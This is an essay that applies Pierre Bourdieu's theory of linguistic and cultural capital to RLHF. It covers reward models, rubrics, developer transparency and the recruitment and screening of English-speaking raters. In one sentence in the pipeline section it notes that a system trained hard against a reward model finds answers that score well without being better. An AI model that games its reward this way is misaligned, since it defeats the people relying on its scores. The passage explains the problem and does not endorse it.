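# Language, capital and human feedback: a Bourdieusian account of who shapes AI reward models and evaluation rubrics

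## How do people's judgments become a reward model or a rubric?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI system learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Later developers followed the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known later that year.

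The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) argued that command of a valued way of speaking is a kind of capital that people can turn into income, connections and authority. AI developers collect many human judgments in English, with instructions also in English. If Bourdieu's account fits this work, people who command the valued kind of English should get into it more easily, earn more from it, and have more say over what counts as a good answer. How much say anyone can have depends on how the training works.

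### From two answers to a reward model

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Developers next train it on questions paired with good answers. InstructGPT's method used about 10,000 of these pairs, most of them written by people. People then compare the model's answers.

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Suppose the model produces two answers, neither of which contains a mistake. One briskly tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests a single run-through and a rest. A rater, working from the developer's written instructions, records which is better, perhaps on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is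 much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, but the training used only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly.

In a case like this, the instructions can determine which answer the rater chooses. If they rank warmth above brevity, the rater chooses the second answer, but the same rater could choose the first if the ranking were reversed. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate, with long lists of corner cases and priorities that the developer and the firm supplying the raters agree on beforehand. He lists as an open question whether paid raters follow them or fall back on their own values.

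One comparison teaches a model almost nothing. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts at this stage to train a second language model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The number is higher for the sort of answer that raters preferred. (Raters disagree, and the mathematics that turns their disagreement into one number has consequences of its own.)

Once the reward model is trained, the next stage of training doesn't need human raters. The AI system writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgments, and a system trained hard enough to raise its scores will find answers that score well without being any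 better.

By this point, a few people's preference for the warmer answer may have become a general habit that shows up on prompts no rater saw. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a philosophical article that shares its main title with Lambert's book, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) trace the same steps in an AI that writes stories. People score the stories for creativity, coherence and emotional impact, a reward model learns to predict the scores, and the AI learns to write the kind of story those people like. Its stories may also become less varied. Raters who prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions could likewise train a system to mislead. González Barman and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the rater group matters. They argue from the philosophy of knowledge and other people's findings, and ran no experiment to measure the size of the effect.

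### From a rubric to a grade

A comparison records which answer won but not the reasons, which a rubric sets out in advance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The criteria should be in ordinary language, and a grader should be able to check each one separately. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

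Lambert prints a rubric with ten criteria for answering a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether the answer names exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are matters of taste, such as whether the answer is well organized, avoids unnecessary detail, keeps a consistent style and uses "informative and engaging language". At least four of the ten concern how the answer is written, so someone had to decide, or let a machine decide, what good writing is.

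Once a rubric exists, an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) can apply it. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, and trained a model on four fifths of them, with the AI judge's score as the reward. Training made five passes through these prompts. Even with one answer per prompt per pass, that required roughly 12,000 criterion checks, and the judging cost about $12. On the prompts held back from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is slightly overstated because the researchers used the same held-back prompts to pick the best version of the model. A second judge's scores also suggested an improvement, but were inconclusive.

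The experts wrote their criteria once, and the judge applied them thousands of times. A rater's verdict on one pair of answers has far less reach, although a reward model trained on many such verdicts has similar reach.

Developers do not always need experts to write rubrics either. Preparing a separate rubric for every prompt is expensive, so they often have a language model do it. Lambert reproduces one prompt in which the model is to act as an expert rubric writer for science questions and produce 7 to 20 criteria, with weights for importance and negative weights for common mistakes. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on machine-written rubrics for 1,204 health prompts, then graded its answers to 500 others against rubrics written by human experts. Training on these machine-written rubrics gave better results than training on those from a rival automatic method at every point checked. In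 *EvoRubrics* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics changes along with the model in training, so the criteria shift as the answers improve. People still design the process and write the initial prompt, but they are a much smaller group than those who used to write the criteria.

### What the ordinary rater still decides

Developers now combine hired raters' comparisons, which the InstructGPT recipe used, with several other kinds of signal. The raters' tastes are therefore only one influence on what a modern AI system does.

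For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests. The training then rewards whatever passes. This check doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though a person or a model chose the problems.

AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. These judgments then train the reward model in the usual way. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI comparison less than a cent. An AI judge's verdicts are more consistent than people's, but they can all share the same bias.

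Anthropic has kept to this approach. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reported in mid-2026 that the company had fine-tuned Claude Opus 5 to follow values set out in its constitution, but had disclosed little else about the training. Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's personality at the company, described a related procedure, "without any human data", in which the model writes test questions, answers them and ranks its own answers against a list of desired traits. People still choose the traits, and Anthropic has said that its researchers closely check how each one affects the model's behavior, so a handful of employees do work that a large pool of raters might have done in 2022.

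Published training recipes combine several methods. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in late 2024, first on about a million example answers, most of them machine-written, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek did most of the reinforcement learning for R1, released in 2025, on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and added reward models for general preferences in the last stage. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then train a single final model to imitate them all.

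Lambert thinks machines have largely replaced people in writing example answers. Academic studies find AI comparisons about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. People still supply the questions and correct answers for tests of finished models, while AI judges do much of the marking. Lambert has first-hand knowledge of the open training recipes but knows the closed ones mostly from what companies reveal, and he says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest models is unknown.

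He also describes the preference stage as largely about style and about likings that are hard to quantify. The raters' power is therefore narrower than it first appears, but power over style matters most for a theory about valued ways of speaking. Some of their influence may also outlast their own work. An AI judge is a trained language model, and if human comparisons went into its training, traces of them probably pass into whatever it grades.

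### Where people can exert influence, and where they need English

A person can affect the reward model or rubric at seven points. English matters at most of them, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect.

| Point of influence | What someone decides there | Is English needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Which tasks, topics and languages the system practices on | Not in itself, but the choice fixes how much of the training is in English; mostly undisclosed |
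| Choosing raters | Whose opinions become data | Typically, for dealing with a US developer; a few developers have described how they tested would-be raters |
| Writing instructions | What "better" means, and which quality wins in a conflict | Typically, at US developers; InstructGPT's published instructions are in English |
| Rating | Which of two answers wins | Yes, wherever the instructions or the answers are in English; how often that is so is undocumented |
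| Resolving disagreement | Whose verdict stands, or whether the comparison goes in the bin | Probably, since it means arguing from the instructions; undocumented |
| Writing rubrics and principles | What an AI judge will look for | Typically; the examples that Lambert prints are all in English |
| Choosing benchmarks | Which improvements count as progress | Typically; MMLU and GPQA, two widely used sets of exam questions, are in English |

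"Typically" here is inferred from where the companies are based and what they have published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Two of the other four, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and there is no reason to assume that their staff write instructions in English.

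The seven points also differ in influence. A rater judges one pair of answers at a time, while whoever writes the instructions affects how every pair is judged. Whoever chooses the benchmarks has a less visible influence. Laboratories pick a few tests, some of them private, and keep adjusting their models to do better on them. If all of those tests are in English, a change that worsens a model's answers in Swahili could go unnoticed.

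### How little developers say about their raters

Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on a hundred transparency indicators, 34 of them about the resources that go into a model. Separate indicators cover where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers who make it receive, and how much they earn and where they live. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34. IBM scored all 34, so this much secrecy is a choice. The scores imply that at least eleven of the thirteen companies do not disclose the mix of languages in their training data.

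Some companies used to disclose more about their raters. In 2022, OpenAI published the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters and described the screening test it used to select them. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described tests of raters' grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the instructions for o3, OpenAI's flagship model in the 2025 index, as "Not disclosed", and the company also scored zero on the treatment of its data workers. Meta received credit in 2024 for disclosing its instructions but lost it in 2025.

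Those scores describe models from the first half of 2025, but later sources give no sign of a change. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organizations and more than 150 documents, found that developers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labor sourcing. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap with their own data. Lambert, writing in November 2026, knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human comparisons and the methods used to collect them, and standard contracts with data suppliers often forbid publication.

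Even the best of these disclosure schemes omit workers' languages. The transparency index has an indicator for the languages of the training text and another for the workers' pay, location and protection, but its definitions don't cover which languages a worker must be able to read or write. A company could therefore get full marks without disclosing whether it hires anyone who doesn't know English.

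## What did Bourdieu say about language and capital, and what does it predict here?

Bourdieu first used the idea of cultural capital to explain why children from different social classes do unequally well at school. He thought that much of what teachers took for talent had been passed on at home over years, and that schools rewarded it as if the children had been born with it. A company that tests would-be raters in English might be making the same mistake, or it might just be checking that they can do the job.

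In *The Forms of Capital* (published in German in 1983 and in English in 1986), Bourdieu defined capital as accumulated labor. He contrasted a society that has capital with roulette, where each spin is independent of the last and anyone can become rich or poor in a moment. Capital takes time to build up and tends to persist, so people's chances depend on what they and their parents have already accumulated.

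### Three kinds of capital

Economic capital is whatever converts directly into money, such as property. Social capital consists of the resources a person can draw on through lasting relationships. Its size depends on how many people someone can call on and how much capital each of them has. Maintaining it takes constant effort, and that effort achieves the most for people who already have plenty, because others seek them out.

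Cultural capital exists in three states. The embodied state is skill and taste that have become part of a person. As with a suntan, nobody can acquire it for someone else. It takes years to build and is lost when the person dies. It also keeps traces of its origins, so an accent can reveal a speaker's region or class long after they have mastered everything else.

The objectified state includes books, dictionaries, paintings and machines. Anyone with money can buy these, but using them takes embodied capital. The owner of a machine has to learn to run it or hire someone who can. Bourdieu asked how an employer could buy capital so closely tied to a person without buying the person. Paying for ratings comes close to doing this. Raters sell thousands of verdicts, and the reward model trained on them retains some of their taste after they have left. The model fits his categories awkwardly, though,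 because the developer owns it and it applies the taste by itself, without the competent reader that a dictionary needs.

Qualifications are cultural capital in its institutionalized state. An examination turns tiny differences in performance into a lasting gap between the last candidate to pass and the first to fail. Someone self-taught may know as much as a certificate holder but can be asked to prove it at any time.

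Symbolic capital, as Woolard (2023) stresses in *Bourdieu and the economics of language in Catalonia*, is the form that any other capital takes when people fail to see how arbitrary its distribution is, a failure Bourdieu calls misrecognition. It has no independent existence, so it isn't a fourth stock alongside these. Misrecognition can happen even when people know the facts. A manager may know that an applicant went to an expensive school and still hear her English as a sign of a clear mind. Cultural capital is especially prone to misrecognition because its transfer is hard to see. A child inherits an ear for good prose gradually, so the transfer is harder to date than a gift of money.

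### What it costs to convert one kind into another

People can turn one kind of capital into another, but the conversion always takes work. Bourdieu measured this work in labor time, counting both the time already stored in the capital and the time needed to convert it. In his account, an afternoon spent choosing a personal gift is what turns money into a relationship, even if those hours seem wasted because giving cash would have been quicker.

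Converting one form of capital into another can also take time. Connections only help when they are needed if someone made them long before and kept them up as if for their own sake. Asking a new friend for a job right away shows that the friendship was a transaction.

The delay brings risk because the friend may be ungrateful or the student may fail. Even if the student graduates, her degree may be worth less than it was when she enrolled because so many others have the same one.

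Bourdieu also connected risk with disguise. Parents who leave a child money do so openly, which exposes them to inheritance laws and to criticism of unearned wealth, but the money is fairly easy to pass on. Parents who pass on cultivation attract much less notice, but the child still has to pass the exams, and nobody can sell or bequeath a degree. (The English text of the essay has loss and concealment varying "in inverse ratio". This looks like a slip, because the next sentence and the later examples run the other way: the better the disguise, the greater the risk of loss. What falls as concealment rises is security.)

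Credentials reduce some of this uncertainty by setting an exchange rate. Once an employer knows what a certain degree is worth, it can compare people who hold it, replace one with another and set a salary without assessing each person's abilities. But in a footnote that matters a good deal for raters' pay, Bourdieu wrote that qualifications "never function perfectly as currency", because their value rises with the value of the person who holds them. The same degree earns more for someone who is already well placed, especially where hiring is informal.

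Groups can also pool their social capital and let a few people use it on everyone's behalf, which Bourdieu called delegation. A delegate who speaks for a party or a profession has far more power than he personally contributed, and he can use it over the members themselves. In *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), Bourdieu argued that most delegates are sincere. Their interests often coincide with those of the people they represent, so they have no reason to notice where the two differ. One sign of delegation is a shift from "I think" to "we think". A rubric is written without even the "we", so the criterion that an answer should be "well organized" reads as a fact about answers, although a particular person decided on it.

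### What makes a way of speaking valuable

Bourdieu had applied this thinking to speech in a 1977 essay, *The Economics of Linguistic Exchanges*, from which Woolard quotes the line "a language is worth what those who speak it are worth". By worth he meant the speakers' economic and cultural power and authority. On this view, listeners judge the speaker's position along with the words, usually without noticing.

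Bourdieu illustrated this with a story from Béarn, in south-west France. A French-language newspaper reported that the mayor of Pau had honored a local poet by addressing the ceremony in Béarnais, and that this "thoughtful gesture" had greatly moved the audience. The audience's first language was Béarnais, so, as Bourdieu pointed out, they could be moved only if they took it for granted that a proper speech is in French. The mayor was a qualified professor whose French nobody doubted, so he lost nothing by speaking Béarnais. Bourdieu contrasted him with a peasant who had won the largest share of the vote in his village but had never dreamed of becoming its mayor because, as he explained in French, he didn't know how to speak.

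The peasant could clearly make himself understood, but Bourdieu distinguished that from being listened to, which takes a competence fewer people have. Language on the Move, a site about language in society, makes a similar point about educated Bangladeshis whose English gets subtitles. Subtitles mark a speaker as lacking authority, even when their English is fluent.

A linguistic market is any setting in which people's ways of speaking earn unequal rewards. One variety of a language dominates the market only when everyone judges other varieties by it. In France this took centuries, and Bourdieu attributed it largely to schools and jobs together. Where industry was scarce, government posts were attractive, and school was the way into them. Parents who spoke a dialect therefore began speaking French to their children, which helped to destroy their own means of expression. Local priests, doctors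 and teachers, who often knew both languages, benefited from the change and became the intermediaries between their districts and Paris.

A national market also needed a kind of language that strangers could use with each other. Bourdieu's example is the dictionary, which lets a writer and a reader who know nothing of each other decode the same text. A developer's rating instructions serve a similar purpose. Whoever writes them will probably never meet the rater, and so must state every preference in explicit, standardized prose.

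In Bourdieu's account, grammarians pick out one group's usage, find reasons for it and turn it into rules, which teachers then use to correct everyone else. He thought grammarians' power came partly from the fact that respect for the approved language is spread much more evenly than knowledge of it. He cited the American linguist William Labov, who found that New Yorkers of different classes pronounced "r" differently but agreed on which pronunciation was better. People who respect the standard but can't meet it therefore help to maintain it. They have absorbed this respect from years of small rewards and embarrassments, and Bourdieu wrote that it is neither submission to force nor a freely chosen belief.

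The effect is strongest on formal occasions. People can ignore the official standard among friends, but it applies again in an office or an exam room. Rating work is closer to the exam room, since it has entrance tests, written rules and graded performance.

Applying Bourdieu's account to AI requires care. Woolard observes that he usually started from a fully unified national market, and her evidence from Catalonia, where wealth and state power favored different languages, shows why that matters. No government has unified the market for AI ratings, though a handful of companies may have done so by issuing similar instructions. She also finds his emphasis on scarcity awkward. A language, like a currency, becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and English is valuable largely because it is so common. Bourdieu's account can still hold if polished, authoritative English is scarce, even though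 English that gets the message across is not, but this has to be shown for raters.

Aniceto and Capdevielle (2023), in *El mercado lingüístico en la sociología de Pierre Bourdieu*, warn against treating the linguistic market in isolation from the rest of Bourdieu's sociology. They argue that disputes over words are disputes among the people who speak them. A study of a reward model would therefore have to establish which phrases the model scores highly, whose phrases they are, and how those people came to have a say.

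### From school to reviewer: an invented career

Suppose Liza grows up in Iloilo, in the Philippines, speaking Hiligaynon at home. Her parents pay for a school that teaches in English, which turns economic capital into embodied cultural capital. This takes money for the fees, the hours her parents work to earn it, and years of Liza's own study, during which she never learns to write an essay in Hiligaynon. She may still never sound quite like classmates who grew up with English at home, a difference Bourdieu thought late learners rarely make up.

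She then earns a degree, which turns her embodied capital into a credential. She gives up several years of full-time wages to get it, and it may lose value as more of her neighbors earn degrees.

After graduating, she applies to an online platform that supplies raters to an AI developer. She passes its unpaid test, which is in English, and starts comparing answers at a fixed rate per task. This turns her cultural capital into money, but some of the capital is lost because the platform's managers have never heard of her university, so her degree brings her less than it would in Iloilo.

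In the evenings Liza explains the instructions to newer raters in a group chat, unpaid. She is turning time into social capital, with no guarantee that anyone will remember her help. A project manager does, and recommends her when a reviewer's post comes up, so the connection becomes a position. When two raters disagree, Liza's verdict now stands as the project's, which makes her a delegate in a small way. Her position also makes her dependent on the project. Bourdieu argued that organizations promote people who have little outside the organization, because they have nothing to oppose it with. If Liza starts to question the instructions, she risks the only authority she has.

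Her capital has now become symbolic, because her colleagues say she has a good eye for quality and no longer mention the school fees, the unpaid test or the evenings in the chat.

But Liza may really have a good eye for quality. Her English may have helped her understand difficult instructions, and her degree may have been a fair sign of persistence. Perhaps the developer's customers write in English. These explanations fit the story as well as Bourdieu's account does.

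### Five predictions that could turn out false

Bourdieu's theory can explain awkward cases a little too easily. An official's refusal to speak Béarnais would count as evidence of the dominance of French, but so would the applause he gets for speaking it. So it helps to decide in advance which findings would count against the theory. The five predictions below are derived from Bourdieu's account, but he did not make them himself. In each, "the prestigious variety" means the standard written English of educated Americans and Britons.

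The first prediction is that developers and their suppliers will take fluent English for good judgment when they hire raters. This follows from misrecognition, since the people hiring see a skill that took years and money to acquire as simple competence. The prediction is supported if fluency counts beyond what the task requires, for instance when a company turns down an excellent judge of Tamil poetry because of her English grammar. Finding that raters need English isn't enough, because anyone who has to follow English instructions does. The prediction fails if applicants who judge equally well have equal chances however polished their English is.

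Raters' pay should depend more on their country of residence and credentials than on how scarce their language is. If a language is worth what its speakers are worth, a rare language whose speakers are poor won't earn raters much. Bourdieu connected profit with scarcity, but he meant scarcity of the competence that everyone already respects. The prediction is wrong if raters with the same credentials, country of residence and task earn clearly more for a scarcer language, and that gap exceeds any pay difference due to credentials or residence. A pay gap between countries is only weak support for the prediction, because employers pay less wherever people have worse alternatives, which can be explained without a theory of language.

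Bourdieu's account predicts that the power to write criteria will be more unequally held than the power to rate. He distinguished the capital needed for acceptable everyday speech from the larger amount needed to produce texts that others treat as authoritative. Grammarians have this larger amount, and by analogy so do people who write instructions and rubrics. Any organization has fewer rule-writers than rule-followers, so finding fewer writers than raters wouldn't support the prediction. It requires that the writers come from prestigious universities and English-speaking countries far more often than the raters do. The prediction is false if the two groups have much the same backgrounds, or if ordinary raters regularly get the criteria changed.

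If people respect the legitimate language evenly but know it unevenly, as Bourdieu claimed, then those whom the criteria exclude should treat the criteria as self-evident. A rejected applicant will conclude that her English wasn't good enough, much as the peasant concluded that he couldn't speak. The prediction would be weakened if excluded people widely described the criteria as one group's taste, or followed them for the money while privately thinking them wrong. This is the hardest of the five predictions to test, because a rater who never complains may agree with the rules or may be afraid of losing her job, and an outside observer can't tell which. Interviews away from the employer would help, and so would evidence of how raters correct their own writing when nobody is grading it.

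Finally, the finished model should favor the prestigious variety, giving an answer a higher score in standard English than in, for example, Nigerian English when the content is the same. Equal scores would refute this prediction, but unequal scores would only partly support it, because the model could have learned the preference from the text it was trained on before any rater saw its answers. To trace the preference to human judgments, researchers would need to compare the model before and after it was trained on those judgments, or compare reward models trained on different groups of raters.

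One prediction could hold even if another fails. For example, companies might hire for polished English and still end up with a reward model that treats every dialect alike.

### Three rival explanations

Economists have long offered other reasons why education and language raise earnings. Human capital theory, which Gary Becker did much to develop, treats schooling as an investment that makes people more productive. In *Human Capital Revisited*, Becker (1994) reported that high school and college greatly raised Americans' incomes even after researchers adjusted for family background and ability, and he cited similar evidence from more than a hundred countries. On this view, Liza earns more because English makes her a better rater.

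Bourdieu thought Becker's theory of human capital naive. In his essay on capital, he complained that Becker had overlooked the most important educational investment, which parents make at home, and had failed to see that ability is itself a product of that investment. His criticism was of Becker's 1964 work and fits Becker's later work less well. By 1994 Becker was writing that small differences in how families prepare young children often grow into large ones by their teens. But he also found that parents pass on less of their earnings advantage than Bourdieu's account might suggest. When American parents earned 20 percent more than the average for their generation, their children tended to earn less than 6 percent more than the average for theirs.

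Becker and Bourdieu also differed over power. Becker challenged people who believe that capital exploits labor by asking whether some workers then exploit others through their human capital. Bourdieu would not have found the idea absurd, because he thought that people with a valued competence can impose the standards by which everyone else's work is judged.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had a different explanation for why graduates earn more. Econlib's *What Arrow Said* (2012) reproduces long passages from his 1973 paper on higher education as a filter. In Arrow's model, college sorts people by abilities they already have, which gives employers information they can't get for themselves, but it adds nothing to anyone's productivity. Arrow stated the case starkly on purpose, and he thought that professional schools and science courses did teach real skills. To critics who said that employers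 would soon discover how good each worker was, he replied that in complex production nobody can tell what one person contributes. This describes rating rather well, since when thousands of people's comparisons go into one reward model, it is hard to say whose made it better. Taubman and Wales (1974), in *Education on a Screening Device*, considered the related possibility that a credential works as a license, so that some well-paid occupations aren't open to everyone.

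Becker accepted that some of this happens but doubted that it explained much. He said that employers want to know how someone behaves at work, and that they would learn more about this from six years in a job than from six extra years of school.

Signaling is the rival explanation closest to Bourdieu's, since in both a language can help people get hired without improving their work. Woolard helps to separate the two. A way of speaking may indicate that its speakers have money or education, and employers may use it as a signal of either. It becomes symbolic capital only when people credit the language itself with the qualities of its speakers, so that the English seems clear or intelligent in its own right. An employer who uses the language only as a signal should drop it when a cheaper and more accurate test becomes available, but one who has mistaken it for the quality itself will keep it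 and may well build it into the new test.

The last rival explanation is that companies buy ratings in the languages their customers use. If most of a developer's revenue comes from people who write in English, it will pay for English ratings, and it will add Japanese or Portuguese when those markets grow.

None of the economists wrote about AI raters, so the entries below are derivations too.

| Prediction | Human capital | Signaling | Customers |
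|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | English helps only as far as it makes ratings more accurate | English counts until a cheap, direct test of rating skill replaces it | Developers want fluent speakers of whatever their paying users speak |
| Pay | Follows accuracy, with extra for a scarce language in demand | Follows credentials, as long as employers can't measure each rater's work | Follows the revenue that a language's speakers bring in |
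| Criteria | The people who know most about the task write them | Nothing distinctive | Writers follow users' tastes and revise when those change |
| Acceptance | Raters accept criteria that produce better answers and object to bad ones | Applicants may see the English test as a hoop to jump through | Raters treat the criteria as a client's order |
| Standard | The model favors a variety only where it is clearer or more precise | Nothing distinctive | The model favors the varieties its paying users write |

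The best test of customers' influence is a variety of English that many paying users write but few people consider prestigious. A developer guided only by revenue has no reason to let its model score that variety lower.

Human capital theory is harder to separate from Bourdieu's account, because both need a measure of how well someone rates. Arrow had the same difficulty with ability, which his model required but which he thought might never be measured directly. When questions have known answers, researchers can check how often each rater is right, then see whether polished English still brings an advantage among equally accurate raters. A choice between a warm reply and a brisk one has no known answer, so raters count as accurate when they agree with the instructions, and whoever wrote the instructions has decided what counts as skill.

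## Who is hired to judge AI outputs, and what does their language earn?

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it treated agreement with its own researchers as a sign of good judgment. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company found about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. More than 96 percent of the dataset was in English, so nearly all of the judging was too. (Sometimes a rater put a simple instruction in another language through a translation service and judged the answer anyway.)

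### InstructGPT's forty contractors

Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers from best to worst, and the researchers, who also wrote the instructions, checked both against their own labels. Applicants then wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Applicants also reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group. The cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a writing grade of 6, but they were not strict, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. The writing exercise probably worked partly as an English exam, although applicants did not take a formal one.

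Ouyang and colleagues describe the people they chose as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they seem to count Bangladesh as part of Southeast Asia. Only 19 of these people answered a voluntary survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About half the team didn't answer, and ten more replies from Americans would have made them the largest group.

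The survey offers some evidence against a crude version of the entry prediction, in which a San Francisco company hires people who sound like its own staff. Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans by more than two to one. Despite their different nationalities, 17 of the 19 respondents had a degree, and seven of those had a master's. This fits Bourdieu's account if schooling in English got them through the test, but it also fits human capital theory, since educated people may be better at a job that consists of careful reading.

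OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened raters, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did. The screening may still have been useful, since it selected for agreement with the researchers rather than with other raters, and was mainly meant to find people who would notice sensitive content. But these figures don't suggest that the screened raters had a rare skill that the others lacked.

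### What a screening test can't tell apart

Suppose a platform gives applicants 20 comparisons and passes anyone who matches the researchers on at least 15, the same 75 percent as OpenAI's soft cutoff. If an applicant has the same chance p of matching on every item, and the items are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 15, 16, and so on up to 20:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 15 to 20

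Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items match. An applicant who agrees with the researchers 80 percent of the time passes with probability 0.80, and one who agrees 70 percent of the time passes with probability 0.42. If 50 applicants of each kind take the test, about 40 of the first group and 21 of the second will pass, so a third of those who pass come from the group the test was supposed to keep out. Average agreement rises from 75 percent among all applicants to just under 77 percent among those who pass.

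A longer test would separate the groups better. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the chances of passing would be about 91 percent for one group and 16 percent for the other. But neither test shows why someone disagreed.

Three applicants could each match the researchers' choices on 14 of 20 items for different reasons. One was in a hurry and guessed. Another read every answer carefully but chose the fuller one on six items where the researchers preferred the brief one, because her teachers had taught her that a full answer shows respect. The third misread a rule to prefer the safer answer unless the other is much more helpful, and ignored the exception. The platform has only their scores, so it can't distinguish these cases and rejects all three.

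Only the first applicant has shown poor judgment. The second follows a different norm, which she could probably set aside if told that the client likes brevity. The third needs the rule explained again. A longer test wouldn't help the second applicant, because her disagreement is systematic and more items of the same kind would only make her failure more certain.

An applicant's English can affect the test result even if no question is about grammar. People with weaker English are more likely to miss an exception in a long sentence, and people who went to school elsewhere are more likely to have learned a different idea of a good answer. A defender of the test could reply that someone who misreads the rules in a test will misread them at work. That is a fair point about the third applicant, but it is less convincing about the second, who was marked wrong only for disagreeing with the people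 who wrote the answer key.

Platforms could tell these cases apart by asking applicants to explain their choices, or by clarifying a rule and retesting them. This would be manageable with 40 contractors, but much harder for the platforms that now do most of the recruiting.

### How platforms recruit now

Outlier, which works with Scale AI, says it has a network of more than 700,000 people. *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, an Outlier recruiting page for people in the United States, asks for native fluency in English with a strong command of grammar, spelling and "cultural nuances", professional writing experience, and a bachelor's degree, held or in progress, in writing or the humanities. Applicants then take a skill assessment. The work includes ranking English answers by clarity and naturalness, so most of these criteria are relevant to the job and don't support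 the prediction that companies mistake fluent English for good judgment.

A page with the same title for applicants worldwide is harder to explain this way. Outlier uses it to recruit blind and low-vision people to evaluate a feature that interprets their surroundings in real time, and says it is looking for native English speakers. A blind person who learned English as an adult could surely tell whether the feature was useful. Perhaps Outlier only meant "fluent", the word it uses elsewhere on the page.

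Two ads from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits people to train and test AI models, allow a closer comparison. In 2026 Mercor sought people it called AI safety experts, who attack a model with hostile prompts to find its weaknesses (red teaming), in English and one other language. Mercor's *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026) requires people to be "fluent" in English and Swedish. Mercor's *AI Safety Experts* requires native fluency in both English and Odia, a language of eastern India. Few people are native speakers of both, and if fluent English is enough for Swedish speakers, it is hard to see why Odia speakers need more. This is the best evidence in these ads that a company demanded more English than the work required. But it comes from only two ads, both copied by other job sites, and the difference may be careless wording. The pattern also isn't a simple divide between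 rich and poor countries, since a similar ad on the job site RiseMe requires native-level fluency in English and Japanese.

Mercor asks for less when the safety work is less specialized. Its *Bilingual Thai Generalist Expert* and *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, both from around September 2026, are nearly identical in wording. Each requires native or near-native command of the language in its title, "business-level written English", and a bachelor's degree, completed or in progress. A student who enrolled last month would qualify, so the degree requirement can't be there for what the student has learned. It looks more like Arrow's filter, in which getting into college is the informative part.

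Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is more openly selective. Applicants need either a recent or in-progress master's degree, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. They then talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid assessment. If signaling were the whole explanation, the assessment should make the university's prestige unnecessary. Mercor's use of both doesn't rule out that explanation, because filtering by degree is a cheap way to reduce the number of applicants it pays to test.

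AI interviews are now routine at Mercor. The job site that carries the German ad lists a video interview for everyone Mercor takes on, and the Swedish ad describes one based on the applicant's resume. A spoken interview could let accent and hesitation affect who is hired for a job that consists of reading and writing. That depends on how the interviewer scores applicants, which outsiders can't check.

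Mercor's German job is open to applicants from most countries, but people from almost 90 others can't apply, however good their English or German is. The excluded countries include Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, where English is an official language. They also include Liechtenstein, one of the richest countries in the world, where people speak German, so neither language nor poverty can explain its exclusion. Payment services, sanctions or tax rules seem likelier reasons.

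Connections help too, and Mercor pays for them. It offers up to $90 for each successful referral to the Thai job, which is between four and five hours' pay, and encourages people to look through their LinkedIn contacts. Friendship is exchanged for money openly here, without the disguise Bourdieu described, although people still had to put effort into forming those friendships.

These ads don't show whom the companies turned away, so they are only weak evidence on whether the entry prediction holds. The native fluency requirement for Odia speakers slightly supports it, but the "business-level" standard in the Thai and German ads slightly undercuts it, since reading English guidelines and explaining decisions in writing takes about that level of fluency.

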